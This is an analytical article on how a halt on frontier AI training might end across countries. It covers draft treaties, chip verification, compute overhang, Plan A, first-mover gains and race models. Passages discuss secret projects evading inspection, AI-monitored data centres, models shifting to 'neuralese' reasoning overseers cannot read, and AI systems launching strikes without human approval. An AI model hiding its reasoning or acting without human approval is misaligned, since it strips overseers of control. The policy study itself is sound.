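# Staggered and differentiated resumption of frontier AI training across countries

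## What a halt on frontier training is and what resuming it could mean

A halt on frontier training is an agreement between states not to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a set limit. Frontier training means training runs intended to produce systems at least as capable as the most capable that exist. Most proposals for a halt foresee an end to it, when states would have to settle which countries may resume training, when, and on what terms. No international halt existed at the start of December 2026, so analysis of how one might end relies on draft agreements, modeling, some AI companies' voluntary pauses in 2026, and older cases in which governments lifted other restrictions unevenly.

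### Training, chips and how to count them

A modern AI system consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. A program gives the system examples or tasks, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The total computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Developers begin with a long run on general data, called pre-training, and then adapt the result in further runs, called post-training. More computation has tended to produce more capable systems, though better methods and data also matter.

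Training a frontier model takes far more computation than a single chip can do in a practical amount of time. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used as a yardstick, performs at best about 989 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 operations (FLOP), a 3 followed by 24 zeros. At full speed, one H100 would need about 96 years to do that, and a thousand would need five weeks. The chips must also exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers normally pack them into data centres with fast links, cooling and a heavy power supply.

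Plans for verifying a halt rely on the fact that large buildings full of expensive, specialised chips are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps in a draft treaty. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Under the draft, governments first locate existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Each country then has 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared sites. It must file a register of those chips, renew it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Inspectors at the sites check whether the chips are running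 existing models or training new ones. Mechanisms built into the chips might one day report this remotely, but they are at an early stage, so the draft relies on people with physical access.

The size limit is 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because a cluster of that size needs about a week for 10^22 FLOP and would need two years for 10^24 at the same speed. An owner who stayed below the size limit and escaped inspection could therefore break the training limit only very slowly.

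Counting chips is not enough to limit capabilities, however, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce what had taken about 2.4×10^26 FLOP at the start. A fixed limit on computation would therefore allow more capable models each year unless something also slowed the research.

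### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that aims for worldwide membership. The two countries are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which can admit others and acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council maintains the definitions, carries out inspections and proposes changes.

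The draft lets developers carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the country must report the run in advance, with its code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models already exceed the main limit and their parameters are public, so nobody can recall them.

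DeepSeek-V3 would have reached three times the main limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because no one can yet predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, and they expected better methods to make models of a given size more capable by the time any agreement took effect. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

Because efficiency improves every year, the draft also restricts research. It would prohibit work that advances general AI capability or would undermine verification, but would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Developers of medium-sized runs could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think these restrictions are enforceable because few people have the skills, likely thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The research restrictions are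 probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because research ideas, unlike chips, have no serial number or location. A single advance can also matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

Scher and colleagues' tentative conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think meeting the conditions could take decades and that five years might not be enough.

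As worded, these conditions describe the state of research and of the world, not a test that one country could pass before another. The draft does let the Technical Body authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities it considers safe, but these exceptions vary by activity rather than by country. Either council member can veto a change in the limits. Both the United States and China would therefore have to agree to raise the ceiling, meaning the most computation or capability that the agreement allows at a given time. A third country would have no vote unless the council had admitted it.

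The draft also lets states keep their chips so that people can go on using today's AI. Scher and colleagues considered having states dismantle the chips and the factories, in which case a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Because the draft keeps the chips, a country with a large stock of them could return to frontier training quickly once the rules allowed it.

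### Conditions for raising the ceiling

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI: Objectives and Exit*, Finke (2026) assumes a limit like MIRI's is in place and asks what should end it. The paper distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the ceiling but leave the agreement in force, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently. Finke expects the ceiling to rise gradually in a series of steps, and notes that a high enough ceiling would amount to termination.

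Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end a halt. Finke surveyed the main agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None of them names criteria that would void the entire treaty once met. Their exit clauses mostly deal with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Some have a fixed term, which ends whether or not the danger has passed.

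Finke then grades seven types of condition on four qualities. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the risk has fallen, even when interested parties try to game it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that a country or the world has met the condition. The other two are how much freedom the condition leaves each state to decide for itself, and whether earlier treaties have successfully used something similar.

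| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term, then a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal of one state after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness (safety research, society's resilience) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
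| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |
| No recorded incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |

These are one researcher's judgements, and one is unsettled, since Finke rates precedent for an agreement with no condition as medium in the table but low in the discussion. The broad pattern matters more than any single rating, and no type scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A date is easy to check but doesn't measure risk, and developers who expected the halt to expire could spend it preparing to expand. A count of incidents is also easy to check, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage incidents, and a low count under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

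Preparedness comes closest to what the parties would want to know, but no one has yet turned it into a usable test. Finke gives an example from research on safeguards against misuse. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none found an approach that drew harmful answers on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty body that had certified the system after the closed test would have done so too early.

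Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they fear it less, Finke expects the other three qualities to matter more, which would favour a plain fixed term.

The recommendation postpones the choice of a test for relaxing the limits. The limits take effect immediately and last five years, during which the parties set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew which limits to adopt. Finke instead sets the limits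 first and uses research to decide when to loosen them.

One weakness is that the halt ends by default. If an extension needs everyone's agreement, a government that wants to resume only has to reject each proposed condition and wait for the term to run out. Finke offers a variation in which a designated subset of signatories could approve the conditions. This would remove the single veto but raise the question of who belongs to the subset.

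A signatory could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to train at the limit, and bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Withdrawal would let one country resume training before the remaining signatories. Apart from withdrawal and a possible global project, Finke's limit rises for all signatories together.

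### Staggered and differentiated resumption

Resumption is staggered when countries restart frontier training at different times, and differentiated when they restart under different ceilings or conditions, whether or not they restart on the same date.

If two countries, A and B, are both under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a staggered resumption could let A train up to 10^26 FLOP from January 2032 and B from January 2033. In a differentiated resumption, both could restart in January 2032, but with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for A and 10^25 for B. The terms could also differ, for instance if both had the same ceiling but only B had to admit foreign inspectors to every run.

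During 2032 the two schedules are similar, since A may train larger systems than B under both. After that, the staggered schedule ends B's disadvantage on a set date, while the differentiated one keeps it in place until somebody changes the ceilings. A ceiling ten times lower is roughly equivalent to a delay. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, B would need about two years of progress to get from 10^25 FLOP what A could get from 10^26 on the first day, or longer if the halt had slowed research.

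States could choose among three basic orders:

- Every country restarts on the same date under the same ceiling.
- A single multinational project, owned or supervised by several states, goes above the ceiling first, while national and company projects stay beneath it.
- Each country restarts once it qualifies, that is, once somebody with the authority to do so finds that it has met the set conditions.

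### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. The United States and China have since begun to talk about AI, though not about a limit on training. In late September 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

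US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The presidents' summit in Shenzhen was to advance the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials held the session due by November, since accounts of the summit describe the presidents' talks but no separate meeting on AI.

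Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese government's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on the guardrails' content, timing or application.

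Bessent was more specific about weapons, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A promise about military decisions also doesn't limit what either country may train.

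The American position on the capability race conflicts with a halt. Bessent said that US laboratories must keep their lead, and Scher and colleagues list losing that lead as a drawback of their draft. Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. If the two countries agreed to stop, they would probably have unequal stocks of hardware, so they would not progress at the same speed even under the same ceiling from the same date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and a tariff truce still to settle.

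## Resuming everywhere at once

The simplest way to end a halt is to choose a date after which every country may resume frontier training under the same rules.

### The case for a common date

If all countries resume training on the same date, none gets a head start on its rivals. A government that expects to restart second has a reason to reject the halt, or to hide some chips in case its turn never comes. With a common date, the rules no longer create that reason, but countries will still restart with different amounts of hardware. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal for a slowdown led by the United States and China, assumes that before the agreement the United States has 80% of the world's AI computing power, China 8% and all other countries 12%, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If all limits ended on one day, American developers could start with ten times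 the computing power of Chinese ones. A shared ceiling would close that gap only if it were low enough for both to reach.

A common date also avoids the need to rank countries. The conditions for resuming can describe the state of research and of the world, as they do in the MIRI draft, so no inspector has to find that one country's laboratories are secure and another's are not. But countries may differ in how well they guard or test models. If everyone waits for the least prepared country, that country can hold up all the others, and if they don't wait, developers whose precautions nobody has approved can resume training. A common date therefore works better when the danger comes from ignorance everyone shares, such as the lack of a reliable alignment method, than when it comes from a few careless countries.

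Compliance is also easier to check when every country resumes on the same date. Until then, any training run above the ceiling is a breach, wherever it takes place and whoever pays for it. Under a staggered schedule, inspectors would also have to find out whom a data centre was working for, because a company from a country still under the halt could rent chips in one that had resumed. Chinese companies already rent chips abroad. After the shared date, though, inspectors have nothing to measure unless a new ceiling replaces the old one.

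### How an overhang builds up

The main objection to a common date is the overhang, meaning the computing power and methods that build up during a halt and that developers can use at once when it ends. The hardware overhang grows if factories keep making chips, for instance to run existing models for more customers, because many of those chips can also train new models. The algorithmic overhang grows if researchers keep finding methods that get more out of the same computation, which they can test in small, permitted runs and apply to a large run later.

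Researchers combine the two parts into "effective compute", which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines as physical computation multiplied by software quality. If one operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software, the better software has multiplied effective compute by ten.

Suppose that during a two-year halt the world's stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. Suppose too that the largest training run after the halt takes the same share of the world's chips, for the same time, as the largest run before it. That first run is then larger in effective terms by a factor of

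(2.5 × 3)² = 6.25 × 9 ≈ 56.

In this example, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 5 a year before the halt, and efficiency grew by a factor of 3, so effective compute grew by a factor of 15 a year. At that pace, a 56-fold increase takes about a year and a half, and ending the halt would release all of that progress at once.

These rates are uncertain. The threefold gain in efficiency is an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. The fivefold growth in computation is the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate for the pre-training of language models from 2020 to 2024. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites this estimate and notes that the rate seems to have fallen since. The chip rate of 2.5 is only an assumption for the example. Plan A, as quoted by Forethought, projects that the world's computing stock will grow about fivefold a year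 from 2030 to 2033 and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040.

The table varies the two rates for a two-year halt. The last column gives each result in months of progress at the old pace of 15 a year.

| What continues during the halt | Chips, per year | Algorithms, per year | First run larger by | Progress released at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 2.5 | 3 | 56 | 18 months |
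| Chip production, with research slowed | 2.5 | 1.5 | 14 | 12 months |
| Chip production only | 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 8 months |
| Research only | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 months |
| Slowed research only | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4 months |
| Research and very fast chip production | 5 | 3 | 225 | 24 months |

Without a halt, effective compute would have grown by a factor of 15² = 225 in two years. The first run in the main example reaches only a quarter of that, so AI is still about six months behind where it would have been. Even in the last row, the first run only catches up with the old trend. To pass it, developers would have to use a larger share of the world's chips for a single run than they did before.

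The danger is the speed of the change. Without a halt, developers would have released several generations of models over two years, giving testers, companies and governments some time with each. After the halt, the next model would be trained with 56 times the effective compute of the one before it. A safety method that works on the old model may fail on the new one, and nobody will have tried it on any models in between.

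The parties could avoid this by raising a shared ceiling gradually, but that would take a long time. Suppose the ceiling starts at the level of the old frontier and rises at the old rate of 15-fold a year, while chips and methods together continue to improve 7.5-fold a year. The gap between what developers are allowed to do and what they could do then halves each year. Closing a 56-fold gap takes almost six years, and the agreement has to hold throughout.

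### Whether an overhang produces a jump

The arithmetic gives the largest training run that developers could carry out, but people disagree about whether developers would start a run that large immediately. Developers would have strong reasons to, because the chips would already be in place, the methods would have passed small tests, and each developer would know that its rivals were free to start at the same time.

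Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect smaller increases in computation. Investors could in theory pay for a huge increase, but because returns are uncertain, they prefer to invest a little, sell the resulting product, and then reconsider. Larger projects also take longer to prepare. This argument is weaker after a halt than before one, because the owners have already paid for the chips and electrical supply, and the rest of a large run costs comparatively little.

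The algorithmic part of the overhang is harder to predict, because some methods show their full benefit only at large scale. In experiments with about 10^15 operations, the transformer was about six times as compute-efficient as the older design it replaced, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. At 10^17 operations, it was 28 times as efficient. Researchers measured the threefold yearly gain in efficiency while training runs were growing quickly. They would probably gain less under a fixed ceiling, so the jump might well be smaller than the table suggests. But a method that looked modest in permitted runs could also turn out much better in the first large one.

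A breakthrough that made frontier chips unnecessary would undermine all of these estimates. A participant in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that breakthroughs made with far less computation than frontier models use have been rare. No government has yet ended an international halt on AI, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

### Plan A's shared ceiling

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for countries to move ahead together. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a year-by-year story with technical supplements. The team's *AI 2040* calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, and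 Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the agreement begins with hardware. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies can design or make them. They trace existing chips much as in the MIRI draft, and the team estimates they could find 98.5%. All known chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can watch what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Participants in an online discussion of the plan hosted by AI Futures Project say that training stops altogether while the governments put the system in place.

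Training then restarts for the United States and China at the same time. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models in the monitored data centres under a ceiling on capabilities. The two countries raise that ceiling together, at the same rate, and the resulting models are available to everyone in the world. Other countries join and accept little say over the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

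In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising at about the level of the most gifted humans. For the rest of the decade, very large numbers of these systems work on alignment and other problems. The developers rely on secured data centres and monitoring by other AI systems and people, rather than assuming that the systems share human goals. The team expects these safeguards to work at this level of capability but not with superintelligence. Around 2040, if the systems have become trustworthy, governments give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, and development towards superintelligence resumes.

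The team doesn't want a much longer delay, mainly because it expects the agreement to collapse eventually, as arms control treaties have. One of the governments might also be training a secret model on the missing 1.5% of chips, though the team thinks such a project would need more than a decade to become decisive. As chips and methods improve, a dangerous training run may one day fit on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

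The fear of secret projects is also why the plan lets the stock of chips grow. Progress can come from more computation or from better methods, and a secret project can copy a method far more easily than it can acquire a million chips. According to a member of the AI Futures Project, a secret Chinese project in the scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The legal projects therefore have about 200 times as much hardware, and they keep their advantage best if most progress comes from hardware.

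Under the plan, companies must publish their research. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (a model's parameters). The team expects companies to spend less on new methods if competitors can copy them immediately. A consortium of the participating governments decides which published methods are too dangerous to use.

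### The dry tinder objection

These choices reduce the risk from secret projects by creating a very large overhang in the open. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, objects to this overhang in the post on "dry tinder". In his analogy, townspeople stop a fire at the city gates and then build huge structures out of dry wood to study it.

His concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. Under the plan's projections, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 5² = 25 times faster than it would have without the plan. If it broke down in 2040, the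 explosion would run about 5⁴, or roughly 600, times faster. Something that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The published but forbidden methods add to the danger because a government that broke the agreement could start using all of them immediately.

The number of countries able to do this would grow too. Each would know that a rival might obtain superintelligence within days, so each would be tempted to move first.

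How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson accepts that if an explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan's enormous stock of chips could create a danger that hadn't existed.

Readers of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* challenged the most extreme figure. One pointed out that research needs time as well as computation. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, no number of chips will give it sooner. Suppose a tenth of a year's research is spent on waiting that computation can't shorten. A 25-fold speed-up of everything else reduces the year to about 50 days, and a 600-fold speed-up reduces it only to about 37. A year's research then can't be done in a day, and the growth in chips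 after 2033 makes little further difference. Even seven weeks would give governments very little time to detect a breach and agree on a response.

The plan's answer is a threat to destroy the hardware. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and Chinese data centres would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If either government broke the agreement, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. Members of the AI Futures Project assume this threat is in place when they defend growth in hardware. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, they call Davidson's criticism constructive.

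Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the offender could have copied the new model out of the data centre or sent troops to defend the site. He doubts most that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres, expecting to lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the agreement. If the two countries destroyed each other's data centres, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. A Chinese government that wanted to win the race would do better not to attack, so the threat is credible only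 if Chinese leaders fear uncontrolled AI more than they fear losing.

The threat is harder still to organise among more than two countries. If Europe caught up, the United States could presumably strike some of its data centres and China the rest. The United States could then no longer stop a European project alone, and it could do nothing about one that Europe and China ran together. This is a serious problem for a plan that would let every country resume at once. Davidson suggests that AI systems could carry out the strikes without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but a false alarm far more dangerous.

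### Stopping the supply of chips

An alternative is to hold back hardware. Davidson leans towards banning new AI chips and chip factories at first and letting capabilities rise slowly through better methods. If that went badly, governments could allow more chips later. Expanding hardware first would be harder to reverse, because governments would have to destroy factories and data centres that much of the economy had come to depend on.

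He sees two drawbacks to better methods. They leak to secret projects, and they may produce models that are harder to supervise. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and developers with plenty of hardware could keep using large models of this kind. With less hardware, they would have a stronger reason to switch to "neuralese", reasoning in strings of numbers that only the model can interpret.

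The "hardwired pause", an October 2026 proposal from Berkeley, would end production of chips capable of training. In the two-year example, that alone reduces the first run after the halt from 56 times the old size to 9 times, or from 18 months of progress to 10. Slowing research by half as well would reduce that progress to about four months. If a fifth of the old chips wore out each year, the factor of 9 would fall to about 6. Developers would then be slow to expand after the common date, because the factories would have to restart first. All of this assumes a reliable difference between chips that can train models and chips that can only run them. If owners could adapt the run-only chips for training, the hardware overhang would return.

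A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed going further and destroying many existing chips, the most advanced factories, and the machines that print the finest circuits. He estimated that a country that abandoned the agreement would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models. China's efforts to build such a printing machine give his estimate some support. Another participant, citing press reports, said they began in about 2019. Former engineers of ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, completed a prototype in China in 2025, and the government hopes it will produce working chips by 2028.

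A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make secret projects more valuable. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter little in a world with hundreds of millions. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, its owner could spend ten years improving its methods and then overtake everyone else. The first participant answered that the chips would probably wear out after about five years and that spies would probably discover the project.

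Freezing the supply of chips would also freeze each country's share. With the shares that Plan A assumes, the United States would resume on the common date with ten times China's computing power, an advantage equal to about ten months of progress at the old pace. China would have little reason to consider that a simultaneous start. Plan A lets China catch up in chips and gives it access to American methods. Davidson objects to this because it would leave China in a much stronger position if the agreement failed.

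## What a country gains by resuming first

The dispute over a common date matters because governments expect a head start to give them what economists call a first-mover advantage. After a halt, that advantage could be military or economic, or it could let the country that resumes first set the rules.

The military gain comes from having AI that can attack networks, design weapons or steer drones before a rival can defend against it. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a China with the lead could "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard objects in *The Race to What?* (2026) that this skips several steps, since drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as a better model. He argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, and asks whether it would outlast the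 next model release.

A country that resumes first gains economically by selling AI earlier and using it earlier in other industries. Rivals with cheaper models can take part of this gain even if their models remain less capable. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from one measurement platform showing that Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracked, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks.

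Anthropic argues in a policy paper on the United States and China that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. A country that resumed training alone would write the first safety tests and technical standards for the new systems, and other countries might find it easier to adopt these than to write their own.

### How much six months is worth

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, tracks this measure. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, citing METR, said in June 2026 that task length was doubling about every four months.

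Suppose two countries start level and the length of tasks their AI systems can handle doubles every *d* months of training and research. If one country resumes *h* months before the other, its systems will handle tasks 2^(h/d) times as long as the other's when the second country restarts. With a six-month head start and a four-month doubling time, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If AI systems help with the research and double its pace, the doubling time falls to two months and the factor rises to 2^3 = 8.

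| Head start | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 |

So if the second country restarts with a system that can do eight-hour tasks, the first has one that can do 23-hour tasks, or 64-hour tasks at the faster pace. Some evidence supports the faster pace. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The four-month figure may already include some of that acceleration.

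The ratio stays at 8 if the second country gets the same help. If it instead has to work at the old pace for its first six months, it improves 2.8-fold while the leader improves another 8-fold, and the ratio grows to about 23. An overhang could make the leader's first step even larger. But the ratio measures only the length of tasks, and nobody has a reliable way to convert it into military strength or national income. A factor of 8 could be decisive in cyberattack and matter little in shipbuilding.

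### When waiting is the best reply

A simple game between two countries, A and B, illustrates when a government would give up such an advantage. Each country either waits until training is safe or resumes early. If only one resumes early, disaster follows with probability *p*. If both do, they race and the probability rises to *q*. A disaster reduces each country's payoff by *D*, wherever it starts. A country that resumes alone gains *G*, and the other loses *L*. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

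| | B waits | B resumes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −L − pD, G − pD |
| **A resumes** | G − pD, −L − pD | −qD, −qD |

If B waits, A's best reply is to wait too as long as

pD ≥ G,

meaning that the expected damage outweighs the gain from going first. If B resumes, A should still wait as long as

(q − p)D ≥ L.

This condition is much harder to satisfy. B has already created the risk *p*, so by holding back A can avoid only the extra danger of a race, and it falls behind B as a result.

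Suppose D is 100, G is 10, L is 15, *p* is 20% and *q* is 30%. If B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and −10 by resuming, so it waits. If B resumes, A gets −35 by waiting and −30 by resuming, so it resumes. Each country does better by matching the other, and A should wait only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will wait.

A staggered schedule puts B in the position of the country left behind. With these numbers, B would break the schedule and start at the same time as A. B would still have a reason to do so if safety research brought *p* and *q* down to zero, because it would lose 15 by waiting its turn and avoid no danger. B's safety reason for accepting a later date is therefore weakest when the halt has achieved its purpose, and B would need some other reason, such as compensation.

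Disagreements about racing are mostly about these quantities. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It argues that racing increases several risks, that its supporters overestimate the prize, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that fear of coming second makes players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The game above gives the same result if *q* equals *p*, because A's restraint then prevents nothing and D drops out of A's decision once B has resumed.

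The two countries may also value the outcomes differently. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, apparently the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). The model has four outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both would like to pause but distrust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't end the sprint.

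### What race models add

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

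When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the best choice comes from balancing two small changes. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Setting *se*/μ equal to 1/*n* gives

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

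More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the analysis for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these disaster probabilities for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Capability range μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
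|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. If teams know at least their own capability, the effect of learning about rivals depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. In the table, learning about rivals makes the less hostile pair safer, but it makes bitter rivals no safer and sometimes more dangerous.

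The case in which every team knows the others' capabilities is relevant to an international halt because inspections would show each government how far ahead or behind it was. In that case, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the next team and *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 brings an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 brings a 20% chance. A long head start is safer than a short one in this model because a team that is far ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken. But in the model, the team behind accepts its position, and the top team always wins.

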